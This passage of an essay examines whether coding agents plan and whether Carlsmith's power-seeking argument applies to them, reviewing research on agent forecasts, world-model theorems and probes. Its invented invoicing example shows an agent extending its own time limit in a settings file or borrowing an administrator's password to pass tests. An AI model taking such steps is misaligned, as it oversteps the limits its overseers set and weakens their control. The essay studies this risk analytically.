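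The sceptic can answer that the agent narrows its choices by habit, without forecasting anything. Kirsh suggests that an expert jigsaw player might spot the right piece at a glance, having learned which features to look for. The same could be true of an expert at repairing date functions.

The written reasoning of coding agents gives some reason to think they do more than react to feedback. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution*, searched 7,955 records for cases where an agent reasoned about what a piece of code would do when run, before taking any action. They found such reasoning in about 67% of the records, and somewhat more often on harder problems. Agents resolved 70% of the issues when they reasoned this way and 51% when they didn't. The gap may be partly due to differences in the agents and problems, and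 an agent might write out a forecast that doesn't influence its next step.

Liu and colleagues then built DeskCheck, a scaffold that requires forecasts. In one case, an agent had to write a function that raises an error if a program calls it from the wrong process. An ordinary agent wrote the function with a faulty condition, spent 14 steps failing to set up a test for it, and submitted it anyway. An agent using DeskCheck first wrote the same faulty function, but then traced what the code would do without running it, found that the error would not appear when it should, and corrected the condition. The trace seems to have led to the correction, and no test result could have. DeskCheck also resolved more issues overall than the two standard scaffolds they compared it with, although it also requires several other kinds of checking. So a language model can forecast well enough to improve its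 repairs when a scaffold requires it to forecast. It is harder to say how often agents rely on forecasts when nothing requires them to.

### Actions that an agent can't try first

Trial and error doesn't work when the agent can't undo its actions. Suppose the developer also asks the agent to send corrected invoices to every affected customer. If the agent has the dates wrong, it will find out from customers' complaints, and undoing the edit won't unsend the emails. An agent that does well at such tasks must either foresee the problem or have a habit that happens to avoid it.

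Kirsh lists other activities that perception alone can't guide, including dealing with others whose behaviour one has to predict, guarding against dangers one can't yet see, and following a new recipe. All of these come up in ordinary software work. A developer may need to change a function that colleagues use, prepare for more customers than the company has now, or follow instructions for an unfamiliar tool.

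But an agent could avoid commands that delete files out of habit, without predicting anything, because the text it learned from presumably contains many warnings about them. It would be stronger evidence of prediction if an agent avoided an irreversible mistake that nobody had warned it about.

One might also reply that the dispute about mechanism doesn't matter, because Carlsmith asks only whether a system is "close enough" to a planner that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as one. By that standard, even the tic-tac-toe table might be close enough if something used it to choose moves.

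This reply works if the agent behaves like a planner wherever we might want to predict it. A table can cover every position in tic-tac-toe, but not every possible repository. An agent that relies on stored responses will eventually meet a case they don't fit, and there it will stop behaving like a planner. The power-seeking argument is about such cases, since it concerns systems that recognise that a resource is useful even though they never had occasion to acquire it in training. The mechanism therefore matters because it affects what an agent does in unfamiliar situations.

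### Telling the two accounts apart

The most useful observations would come from cases where the usual repair is wrong and no test reveals this in advance. The invoicing repository could provide several such cases.

| Change to the example | If the agent relies on feedback and habit | If the agent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has written the import test | It swaps day and month, sees the date test pass and stops | It protects the American orders anyway |
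| A note says that another program, outside the repository, will reverse the day and month from tomorrow | It makes the usual swap | It allows for the reversal in its first edit |
| A script called "preview_invoices", which the agent has read, actually emails every customer | It runs the script, since previews are normally harmless | It doesn't run the script |

No single result would settle whether an agent predicts the effects of its actions or only reacts to feedback. An agent that doesn't predict them might still protect the American orders because it always checks what else uses a function, and one that does predict their effects might overlook the note. But if a sceptic has to suppose a new habit for each unusual case, that explanation is weaker than supposing that the agent predicts what its actions will do.

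Testing whether predictions drive the agent's behaviour requires changing a prediction while keeping the task the same. The developer could tell the agent, truthfully, that the company stopped taking American orders last year and is about to delete the import code and its test. If the agent added the setting to protect those orders, it should now make the plain swap. Researchers could also try altering whatever represents the edit's expected effect inside the language model, much as others did with the unit that tracked reviewers' opinions. If the agent makes the same edit regardless of what it expects the edit to do, its predictions don't determine which edit it makes, even if they are accurate.

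## The view that software planning is real but too narrow for the argument

If experiments showed that coding agents choose their edits by predicting what the edits will do, the agents would be planners, but perhaps only in the way that AlphaGo is. Like AlphaGo, a coding agent may plan well with a model that leaves out whatever would make power useful to it. The agent's model might cover only files, commands and tests.

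People who take this view can accept that a repository is enough of a world to plan in, but they doubt that the power-seeking argument is about this kind of planning.

### What strategic awareness requires

Strategic awareness is Carlsmith's condition that a planner's models be broad and accurate enough to show what gaining and keeping power would bring about. He offers two questions as a rough test:

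- What would happen if I had access to more computing power?
- What would happen if I tried to stop humans from turning me off?

The planner's models should let it answer these questions about as well as a human could. The question about computing power requires some understanding of what the system's own performance depends on. The question about being turned off also requires a model of people, including what they would notice and how they would react.

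AlphaGo's planning is too narrow for the argument because its model contains only the Go board. Twice as many processors would probably make it play better, but its model cannot represent having them.

Self-driving cars fail less obviously, since their models cover part of the real world, including people. Carlsmith thinks that neither their route planning nor their short-term predictions about traffic are broad enough to answer questions like these, though he says he hasn't investigated it. The car's model covers the possibility that a pedestrian might step into the road, but not that a person might take the car out of service. So an agent that works on a repository isn't strategically aware just because the repository contains real customers' orders.

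Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an encyclopedia entry on a closely related concept, lists what an agent would have to understand about its situation: that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that its programmers are agents too, and that the wider world can matter to its goals. Different parts of this knowledge make different strategies available. An agent that knows it can't act once the computer is off has a reason to look for ways to keep it on. If it also knows that the programmers make decisions based on their beliefs, it has a reason to influence those beliefs.

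According to Arbital, an agent's programmers could give it this understanding, or the agent could learn the facts itself, either because it is already general enough or because it becomes so by improving itself. Language models seem to learn much of it from text. Carlsmith notes that training a system on a large part of the internet is a poor way to limit what it understands about its situation.

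The condition also requires a system to use its models of these things in making plans. Carlsmith says that a system like GPT-3 wouldn't qualify, however sophisticated its models were, unless it used them to plan. A language model could therefore answer both of his questions well in conversation and still not meet the condition.

The comparison with AlphaGo is weakest here because the language model inside a coding agent has knowledge that AlphaGo lacks. It can explain at length what more computing power does for a program and how people treat software that refuses to stop. Anyone who says the agent's model is too narrow must therefore mean that the agent doesn't use this knowledge when it chooses what to do. That is possible. A person may know that a colleague keeps the office keys in a drawer and never think of the drawer while working on a spreadsheet. But this is a claim about how agents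 behave, and it needs a kind of evidence that the same objection to AlphaGo doesn't.

### One rule and three models

An invented example shows why the breadth of the model matters. Suppose the developer of the invoicing software gives the agent a harder task, which is to make the import code read every date format that American customers use. The 40-minute limit still applies. The agent always chooses the plan *p* with the highest probability of passing the tests, P(pass | *p*), according to whatever model it has.

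Suppose that, of 100 attempts at such a task, 70 pass. Ten fail because time runs out, and 5 fail because the agent can't see the real orders, which are in a company database, and guesses wrongly about an unusual format. The other 15 fail because the task is too hard for the agent, whatever resources it has.

| What the model covers | Best plan the agent can find | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
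| Files and tests | Repair the code | 0.70 |
| Also the machine's limits | Lengthen the time limit, then repair the code | 0.80 |
| Also people and their permissions | Get wider access, lengthen the limit, and check the repair against real orders | 0.85 |

With a model of only files and tests, the agent compares possible repairs and picks the best. It can correctly predict that changing the number 40 to 180 in a settings file it can edit would change the file, but the edit looks useless because no test reads that file. If the model also includes the program that reads the number and shuts the agent down, the agent can predict that the same edit would prevent 10 failures in 100. Adding an administrator who can open up the database to the model lets the agent work out how to prevent another 5.

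The objective and the rule never changed, and nobody gave the agent a preference for time or access. Editing the settings file was always physically possible, but it became an option for gaining resources only when the model represented its effect. Carlsmith makes the similar general point that an AI's options depend on its capabilities and environment, and also on its world model, which provides its picture of what it can do.

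A better model can also rule out options. Suppose there is a chance *f* that the administrator finds the request suspicious and stops the agent altogether. Then the plan to get wider access passes with probability 0.85 × (1 − *f*), which exceeds 0.80 only if *f* is below about 6%. An agent that understood the administrator better might therefore decide not to request wider access.

A sensible employee would also ask for access to the orders, so asking isn't necessarily bad. Carlsmith is worried about power that a system's designers didn't intend it to have. But under the rule, only passing the tests matters, so if borrowing the administrator's password worked as well as asking, the agent would have no reason to prefer asking.

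### Two readings of the planning condition

On one reading, the agent that models only files and tests meets the planning condition but lacks strategic awareness, because only strategic awareness requires breadth. Another reading interprets the planning condition by its purpose. Carlsmith says he aims to pick out the kind of goal-oriented thinking that makes arguments about the usefulness of power relevant to what a system does. Those arguments aren't relevant to this agent, because it can't recognise that more time would help it. On this second reading, then, the agent doesn't plan on a model of "the world" in the relevant sense.

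*Alignment report reviewer questions* gives the purposive reading some support. It contains one reviewer's answers to questions about the report from Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, along with Carlsmith's replies. The reviewer asked why planning should be a key property at all, since a chess program that plays enough games will learn to protect its queen without planning, if keeping the queen is useful. Carlsmith replied that what matters is whether a system decides what to do by modelling the effects of its actions. His central reason for focusing on planning was that such a system, if its models also include strategic awareness, is by definition in a position to notice and respond to incentives to gain power.

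Carlsmith's text suggests, though, that breadth is not part of the planning condition. He says that his aim is also the aim of the next subsection, on strategic awareness, so the two conditions can serve it together without each having to serve it alone. He also accepts game-playing programs as planners, which supports the same reading.

The same reviewer suggested defining an APS system more simply, as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would give it very significant, lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected, in replies recorded by Open Philanthropy, that this would include systems that can generate plans but don't use them to pursue any objective. He evidently wanted the planning condition to exclude such systems, which a condition about knowledge would not do.

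The purposive reading is still a useful warning about what we can infer. Carlsmith says the step from planning to power-seeking is one of the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead. The step relies on the prediction that we should expect a system to seek power if it would be planning for a problematic objective in some situation, power would promote that objective there, and its models put it in a position to recognise this. He tried to define his terms so that such predictions would hold, but he admits that looser definitions may not support them, and that people could switch from a looser definition to a stricter one mid-argument. Someone would make this mistake if they called a coding agent a planner because it compares edits, then expected it to seek power because planners do.

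The agent that models only files and tests isn't an APS system on either reading, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The readings differ on whether it fails one condition or two.

Carlsmith moved the boundary a little in his later work. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* treats strategic awareness as part of what a system needs for its search to include plans for taking over. His 2025 essay groups strategic awareness with planning under the heading of agency, and he sums up the group as planning with models that let a system recognise and consider the benefits of seeking power. That is close to the purposive reading, although he still lists the capacity to plan separately.

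### Drexler's case for specialised systems

If a coding agent is safe because its planning is narrow, we need a reason to expect it to stay narrow. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argues that there is little practical need for broader planning. He describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which people develop different systems for different tasks, including the task of developing more systems. Together, these systems could do anything a single general agent could do.

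Drexler also argues that training keeps such systems focused. He thinks that optimising a system harder for a bounded task tightens the constraints on its behaviour, although people often assume it loosens them. His reason is that effective optimisation reduces the effort a system spends on modelling and searching for things outside the task.

The agent in the example poses a problem for this argument, because knowing about the time limit can raise its chance of passing from 0.70 to 0.80 and so isn't a distraction from its task. Training would encourage the agent to lengthen the limit if the developers' setup allowed this and still rewarded it for passing. Drexler could reply that resource limits are part of how developers define a task, and that developers should put the settings file out of the agent's reach. That would work in this case, but optimisation would then keep the agent within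 its task only where the developers' precautions held.

Drexler accepts that a small goal can lead to a large plan. Around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out in a conversation that turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess. But Drexler thinks this applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration, whereas practical tasks are bounded or can be. However much intelligence goes into a translation, Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, so acquiring resources for the long term would only waste effort.

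Drexler's argument applies even to models with broad knowledge, which makes it more relevant to coding agents than the comparison with AlphaGo. A translation system needs to know about sport, technical subjects and human motives to translate well, but it still only turns one string of text into another. As Drexler puts it, "Bounding task focus does not require bounding world knowledge". Someone who thinks software planning is too narrow for the argument could likewise say that coding agents know plenty about people and power but never need that knowledge to repair a date function.

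Translation is an easy case, however, because the system's work ends when it outputs the text. A coding agent's output includes commands that the scaffold runs, and the agent can then build on the results. Drexler leaves open how many tasks resemble translation. He also says there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that several services working together might unintentionally start to behave like an agent. He expects people to build general agents unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want to.

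### The pull towards generality

Carlsmith agrees with much of this. An iPhone's flashlight is worse than the best flashlights, and human organisations also gain from dividing up work. A system that excels at one kind of scientific research but can't hack, persuade or invest seems about as useful for curing cancer as one that can do everything, and much less dangerous.

People carry iPhones because one device is more convenient than several, and Carlsmith gives similar reasons to expect general AI systems. A general system can adapt when the task changes, and one assistant that handles email, scheduling and travel needs less coordination than a separate one for each. It may also be cheaper to train a general system first and adapt it to particular jobs, especially jobs with little training data. His example is GPT-3, which learned to predict text of all kinds before further training prepared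 it for tasks such as coding.

Coding agents came about in much the way he describes. A language model with wide knowledge chooses the edits, and the restriction to software comes from the task, the scaffold and perhaps some of the training. AlphaGo, by contrast, never had knowledge of anything but Go.

Ordinary software work also rewards a broader model. An agent that knows it has 40 minutes can choose a repair it can finish in that time, and one that knows who manages the orders can ask that person what an odd date means. A company would reasonably pay more for such an agent. The same knowledge also reveals the options in the lower rows of the table, so developers can't easily make an agent more useful in this way without revealing those options to it.

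Even if every system stays specialised, a combination of them may not. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's planning with several systems. One predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, and another generates plans that the first predicts will do well. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks for other systems. No single system is trying to maximise earnings within the law, but the combination plans towards that objective and has strategic awareness. A coding agent could be one of the systems that receive the tasks. Its own model might cover only software, even though the larger system's plans covered the whole company.

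A narrow skill also doesn't guarantee safety in a system that has strategic awareness. Carlsmith points out that such a system could spread widely if it specialised in breaking into computers and copying itself. He also mentions systems with broad abilities that plan strategically only on a narrow set of inputs. Coding agents may resemble these systems more than they resemble AlphaGo or a fully general agent. If so, the breadth of an agent's planning could vary from task to task.

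### Options an agent never considers

An agent could also have a broad model, use it in planning and still never consider seeking power. Carlsmith has treated this as a separate condition since 2024. In the 2025 version, Carlsmith says the system's search has to include a "rogue option", meaning a plan to gain or keep power in problematic and unintended ways.

Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons a search might leave such a plan out. Sometimes the system would have rejected the plan anyway. In the example from *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, someone who goes to fetch you a coffee doesn't consider taking over the world to make sure they get it, and would dismiss the idea if it came up. In other cases the system would have chosen the plan if it had thought of it, like a sociopath who hasn't noticed that robbing an elderly neighbour would be profitable. Carlsmith finds it more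 worrying to rely on this kind of oversight, because people would be safe only as long as a superintelligent system kept making a mistake by its own standards.

A developer who watches an agent finish the import task within 40 minutes can't tell whether it overlooked the option of changing the limit or would have rejected it. She could learn more by mentioning in the task description that the limit is in a settings file that the agent's account can change, without saying whether the agent is allowed to change it. An agent that would have rejected the plan will still leave the limit alone, while one that had overlooked it now has a reason to change it. If an agent leaves the limit alone even though changing it would clearly help, it isn't just choosing the plan most likely to pass, and its criteria must include something else, such as staying within the limits that people set.

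Carlsmith had already discussed such gaps in 2021, describing planning that is "pruned" to leave out power-seeking. Training might produce pruned planning, because developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they observe, and perhaps any sign that a system is thinking about it. But a system with a flawed objective and an accurate model would have to keep passing over power-seeking even though it would help the system pursue that objective, and Carlsmith suspects that this would be delicate to achieve.

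He cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel's comparison with murder, which people rarely consider, perhaps because others have successfully taught them not to. But in most people's circumstances murder wouldn't serve their aims anyway, so they lose nothing by never thinking about it. The agent in the example, however, loses 10 passes in every 100 by never thinking about changing the time limit, so training that rewards passing would work against that habit unless developers also penalised changes to the limit.

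### A coding task due in ten minutes

An agent may also have too little time for power to be useful. In Carlsmith's example, an agent has ten minutes to finish a coding task and no time to break into other computers. Power is useful only if the agent cares about outcomes far enough ahead for it to get the power and use it.

Suppose an agent takes 8 minutes to break into the other computers, which then take another 5 to produce anything useful. Those 13 minutes are too long for a task due in 10, but trivial for a week-long project. A more capable agent might need only 3 minutes in total, so Carlsmith warns that a time span short enough to be safe now may not stay safe.

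Short deadlines give less protection when the agent can change them. Editing the number in the settings file takes a few seconds and gives the agent more time for everything else. In a footnote, Carlsmith mentions a related possibility, that an AI might find ways to stop and start its own internal clock.

The time-horizon condition concerns how far ahead the agent cares about the consequences of its actions, not its deadline or how long it runs. An agent that runs for 40 minutes but cares whether the invoices are correct next year has some reason to set up things that will outlast the run, such as an account that stays open. An agent that works for a week but cares only about the next test result has little use for such an account. Carlsmith thinks that short-sighted agents are also more likely to give up a form of power once they have finished with it.

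It is unclear how far ahead developers will want their agents to care. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for agents with unlimited time horizons, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking. Others are longer, such as helping a company grow over five years. He also suggested in 2021 that training on tasks with many sequential steps would probably produce longer-term objectives by default. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* calls the time horizon a weak point in the usual case for AI risk, because people often assume that an AI will care about the entire future and give little reason why it should.

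When Carlsmith writes about dangerous agents, he generally has in mind a time horizon of more than a month or so. An agent that cares only about passing a test within 40 minutes falls far short of that, though one whose job is to keep the invoicing software working from year to year might not.

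## Whether coding agents predict the effects of their edits

Even people who say coding agents plan too narrowly assume that they plan. An agent plans if it predicts what an edit will do before making it, and if the prediction affects its choice. Successful repairs can't show whether it does either. A mathematical theorem about versatile agents and experiments on what language models can predict about code provide better evidence.

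### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that does well at enough different multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They were responding to Brooks's idea that an agent can use the world as its own model. Their theorem applies whatever the agent's design or training, but it makes several assumptions about the environment:

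- It has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions.
- The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities p(*s′* | *s*, *a*) don't change over time.
- The agent sees the whole state.

The agent must choose its actions without randomness. Each of its goals is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and the failure rate *δ* is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

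The proof works by offering the agent choices that reveal what it knows. Suppose one of the invoicing tests calls an outside service and passes only some of the time, and the agent can't influence the result. The agent may pursue either of two goals, both of which involve running the test 50 times. For the first, it must begin by listing the files, and the test must pass at most 30 times. For the second, it must begin by printing the date, and the test must pass more than 30 times. A competent agent will usually begin with the action that goes with the likelier result. We can replace 30 with other numbers and note where the agent changes its choice. If it does so at about 35, it is acting as though the test passes about 70% of the time.

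Richens and colleagues showed that anyone who could put enough of these choices to the agent could estimate every transition probability in the environment. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* the estimate, the error is at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

Each run of the test adds two sub-goals (running it and getting a certain result), and the opening action adds one, so 50 runs make a goal of depth 101. With *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. If the agent can only manage goals of depth 10, the maximum error rises to about 0.25, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model.

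The guarantee is weak for rare events. If *P* is 0.01, the deeper of these two limits is about 0.015, which is larger than *P*. A competent agent could therefore act as though a command never wipes a database when it does so once in a hundred runs.

The theorem also gives no useful guarantee for agents whose goals extend only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues proved separately that even an optimal agent of this kind needn't have learned the transition probabilities, because an agent can be optimal for such goals whatever the probabilities are. Such an agent is much more short-sighted than Carlsmith's example of an agent with ten minutes to finish a task. An agent that works through a repair over 40 turns has a multi-step goal, even if it cares about nothing that happens afterwards. But an agent that treats each error message as a new problem and tries only to clear it might be short-sighted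 enough for the theorem not to apply.

The result assumes that an agent is competent at every goal. Real agents rarely are, so Richens and colleagues also tested what happens without this assumption. They trained agents on records of random wandering in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the world models inferred from the agents' choices were accurate on average, and the models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The result may therefore hold for agents with uneven competence, although a 20-state environment is far simpler than a repository.

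The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model. As Richens and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. A table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, since we could recover the probabilities from it. A sceptic can therefore still say that coding agents act from habit. But even a versatile agent that acts from habit has to learn how its environment works, because habits good enough for so many goals would contain that knowledge.

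It is also unclear whether any coding agent meets the proof's conditions. The proof requires competence only on a small set of either-or goals, like the ones about the unreliable test, but success at repairing bugs doesn't measure that competence.

### Agents that see only part of the environment

A coding agent sees only part of its repository, and language models usually choose their words with some randomness. The original theorem excludes both cases. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that randomise and to environments they can only partly observe. The extended version requires a failure rate below one half, and its guarantee is looser. For a goal of depth 101, with the same *P* and *δ* as before, the error could be about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

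The extension holds even in an environment where every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals in the proof concern the environment's true state and the agent has unlimited time. After the agent's first action, moving at random works as well as any other strategy, since the agent will eventually encounter the relevant situation often enough. It only needs to know which of two results is more likely. The proof therefore tests whether the agent knows the odds, but not whether it can navigate an environment it can't see.

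Cifuentes points out two changes that could mean the result no longer holds. One is defining goals by what the agent observes. If the goal is for the terminal to print "passed", the agent may not need to know anything about the hidden state that produced the message. The other is penalising the agent for taking a long time, since moving at random would then no longer be the best strategy.

Both changes matter for coding agents. The agent in the invoicing example has 40 minutes, and most agents have some limit on their turns. It is harder to say what a coding agent's goals are about. An agent that stops when its own tests pass seems to have an observation as its goal. But developers often train agents with rewards from hidden tests, which depend on what the code actually does, and this brings the agents' goals closer to those in the proof. The extension removes one objection to applying the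 theorem to repositories, but it doesn't show that the theorem applies to the agents people use.

### A model only where the agent is competent

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that uniform competence is an unrealistic assumption. They proved that if an agent is less than optimal and bases its choices only on the current state and its goal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a goal deep enough that the agent fails more often than that. For example, if an agent is 90% as likely as the best possible agent to succeed at one difficult step, and a goal requires that step 30 times, its chance of reaching the goal is about 4% of the best possible agent's.

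They therefore give a guarantee for one transition at a time. If the agent does well at goals that depend on a particular transition, its choices determine that transition's probability to within

1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2*δ*)) + *δP*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2*δ*).

At depth 10, with *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, this comes to about 0.09, compared with 0.25 under the original bound. Certifying a transition requires already knowing its true probability, but in software one can often find it by running the command many times.

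The theorem gives no such guarantee for transitions outside the certified set. Lu and colleagues observe that an agent can often succeed with a completely wrong model of whatever doesn't affect its task. An agent's skill at software therefore supports only limited conclusions about the power-seeking argument. If the invoicing agent were competent at a wide range of goals that depend on the date code, the theorem would guarantee that its choices contain a model of how edits affect that code. The theorem would guarantee a model of the program that enforces the time limit only if the agent were also competent at goals that depend on that program, and it would not guarantee a model of how an administrator would respond to a request for access.

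The theorems set a minimum for what a coding agent must know about the environment where it performs well, so they are equally compatible with domain-bounded planning and with an agent that has a much broader model.

### Training a language model to predict what code does

Meta's FAIR CodeGen team tried to give a language model this knowledge directly. *CWM* (2025) describes the resulting 32-billion-parameter model, Code World Model, which the team trained on two unusual kinds of data.

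The first was a collection of execution traces from more than 120 million Python functions. A trace lists each line of code as the computer runs it, with the values of the function's variables afterwards. For the invoicing software's date function, a trace might show that one line splits "05/12/2026" into "05", "12" and "2026", and that the next sets the month to 5. The model learned to predict the next line to run and the values it would produce. The traces left out effects outside the function, such as changes to files.

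The other kind of data was 3 million records of agents working in about 3,150 repositories. Some tasks were real issues, and others were faults the team introduced, for example by swapping two variables. The team kept failed attempts because these also show how a software environment responds to actions. It trained the model to predict the environment's responses as well as the agent's actions, but skipped a random half of the responses because they were repetitive.

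On CruxEval, a benchmark for predicting the output of short Python functions, Code World Model got about 88% right when it wrote out a full trace and 94% when it reasoned in ordinary language. About 97% of the intermediate states in its traces were exactly right. So a language model can learn something very close to p(*s′* | *s*, *a*) for small pieces of code.

To see whether this helps with repairs, the team trained smaller models on different mixtures of data and tested them on CruxEval and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from public repositories.

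| Training data | Outputs predicted correctly | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data and past code changes | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus execution traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| The same, plus traces and agents' records | 74.5% | 22.1% |

The traces made the model far better at predicting what functions return, but no better at fixing issues. The model may have learned to predict without using that ability when choosing edits. Or repairing a repository may depend mostly on other things, such as finding the right file, and only a little on knowing the values of a function's variables.

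Adding the agents' records raised the share of fixed issues by 3.7 percentage points, or about 18 issues. But these records contain both actions and replies, so the model might have improved by imitating the agents' actions or by learning what those actions cause. Training one model to predict only the actions and another to predict only the replies could separate these two explanations.

The full-sized model fixed 53.9% of the issues in a single attempt, after further training that the smaller models didn't receive. *CWM* doesn't compare it with a full-sized model trained without the special data, so we can't tell how much its predictive abilities contributed. The paper does include an example of the model using predictions in its work. Given a programming contest problem, the model writes a program, makes up some inputs, predicts the correct outputs and then runs the program to compare.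 The team hadn't directly trained it to do this. But this is a single, selected example, and the model makes the predictions after writing the program, so they help it check the program more than decide what to write.

### Where the predictions fail

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) found that strings, which are pieces of text such as "05/12/2026", accounted for 73% of the wrong answers Meta's model gave on CruxEval but only 46% of the outputs.

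To test whether complicated programs caused the errors, Rahmani used short programs that apply several simple functions one after another. With numbers, lists and other data that weren't strings, the model made no mistakes on programs with five functions, although there were only ten such programs for each type of data. With strings, it got 75% right with two functions and 25% with five. It handled the string functions correctly about 95% of the time individually, so if its errors had been independent, it should have got about 79% of the five-function programs right.

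Rahmani's explanation is that language models read text in chunks called tokens rather than letter by letter, and the same characters can fall into different chunks depending on what surrounds them. For instance, "-." is a single token when it appears alone, but that token doesn't occur in "a-.-.b", so a model asked to split the longer text wherever "-." appears may fail to find it. The dates in the invoicing software are strings, so this model might predict the effect of an edit to the date function less reliably than the effect of an edit to a sum.

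Long programs caused a different problem. Rahmani gave the model programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of a few variables, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines. Usually it had miscopied the next line of the program, which made every later value wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model got 90% of the final values right after 128 lines. It could predict the effect of a line of code but tended to lose its place in the program.

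A coding agent that runs its tests receives real output from the scaffold after every command, so it can keep correcting its mistakes. An agent predicting before an edit whether a long test will pass has no such help. If other language models share the weakness Rahmani found, agents have good reason to combine short predictions with frequent tests, and they would then seem to depend on feedback more than their abilities require. But Rahmani studied a model that writes out traces line by line. An agent that reasons in words can skip the routine parts of a program, and it may make different mistakes.

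### Reading test results from an agent's internal activity

Training a model to predict code shows what language models can learn, but not what an ordinary coding agent represents while it works. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) studied these representations in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, using 22,714 runs on 1,231 tasks. The agents ran on two mid-sized open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, with the same simple scaffold. After each edit, the researchers checked whether the new version was valid code, whether it passed all the tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether it broke any test that had passed. They trained probes to recover these facts from the language model's internal activity.

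The probes' accuracy is given as AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment when the code passes its tests than to a randomly chosen moment when it doesn't. A probe that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The best probes for whether the code passed all its tests reached 0.83 on Qwen3.6 and 0.73 on Laguna. Probes trained on scrambled labels stayed at about 0.5, so the probes' flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

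Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the code would pass its tests some number of steps later, after edits that the agent might not have made yet. These are the approximate results for Laguna on two sets of tasks:

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

They call the distance over which such predictions work the agent's "latent programming horizon" and put it at up to roughly 25 steps. If the activity does reflect edits the agent has not yet made, it would be some of the most direct evidence that ordinary coding agents look ahead.

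However, a probe could achieve much of this by recognising easy tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent passes the tests on 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. A probe that detected only whether a task was easy would have an AUC of 0.80, without any information about the code. Silva and colleagues cite earlier work that predicted whether a language model would answer correctly from its activity on the question alone. Their precautions don't rule out this explanation. They tested the probes on tasks not used in training, which prevents a probe from memorising tasks but not from learning what easy tasks have in common. Scrambling the labels removes their connection with difficulty too, so a probe that detected only difficulty would also do better than this control.

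Difficulty can't easily explain the whole pattern, because a task's difficulty doesn't change during a run. A probe that detected only difficulty should predict the result 50 steps ahead about as well as the present one, but these probes did much worse at 50 steps. Difficulty might still explain the weak signal that remains at 25 and 50 steps.

The stronger signal at zero steps has another possible explanation. The code fails some of its tests at the start of each task, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. The agents also made few edits, with a median of two in runs that typically lasted about 52 steps. The test result can't change between edits, so a probe that predicts the result 25 steps ahead may often only be detecting whether the present code is correct.

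Silva and colleagues ran up to ten attempts at each task, so they may already have the data to separate these explanations. One could compare pairs of attempts at the same task, at about the same stage, just before an edit that makes the tests pass in one attempt and leaves them failing in the other. If the probe could still distinguish the two, neither the task's difficulty nor the stage of the run would explain its accuracy.

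Even that wouldn't show that the agent uses the information, as Silva and colleagues acknowledge. They mention that other researchers found an internal feature a model needed to write correct code, but that work was on isolated snippets rather than agents editing a repository.

Planning would also require the agent to predict the effects of edits it decides not to make. The invoicing agent would have to compare the effects of swapping the day and month with those of adding a setting for the date format. The probes predict only the results of what the agent goes on to do. This might show only that the agent can detect whether a repair is going well, which it could do without comparing alternatives.

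### What agents expect of their own repairs

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents estimated a coding agent's chance of success at different stages of its work. In the paper's opening example, one agent gives a 72% chance before anyone has written any code, and another raises this to 78% partway through. The coding agents succeeded between 22% and 35% of the time, depending on the model, and all the agents making estimates were systematically too optimistic.

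Overconfident predictions can still be useful for planning. Suppose an agent gives a 90% chance of success to every repair that will work and an 80% chance to every repair that won't. It is badly overconfident about the failures, but it will always choose a repair that works over one that doesn't. To compare edits, an agent must rank them correctly, and we can't infer much about whether it can do that from how optimistic it is on average.

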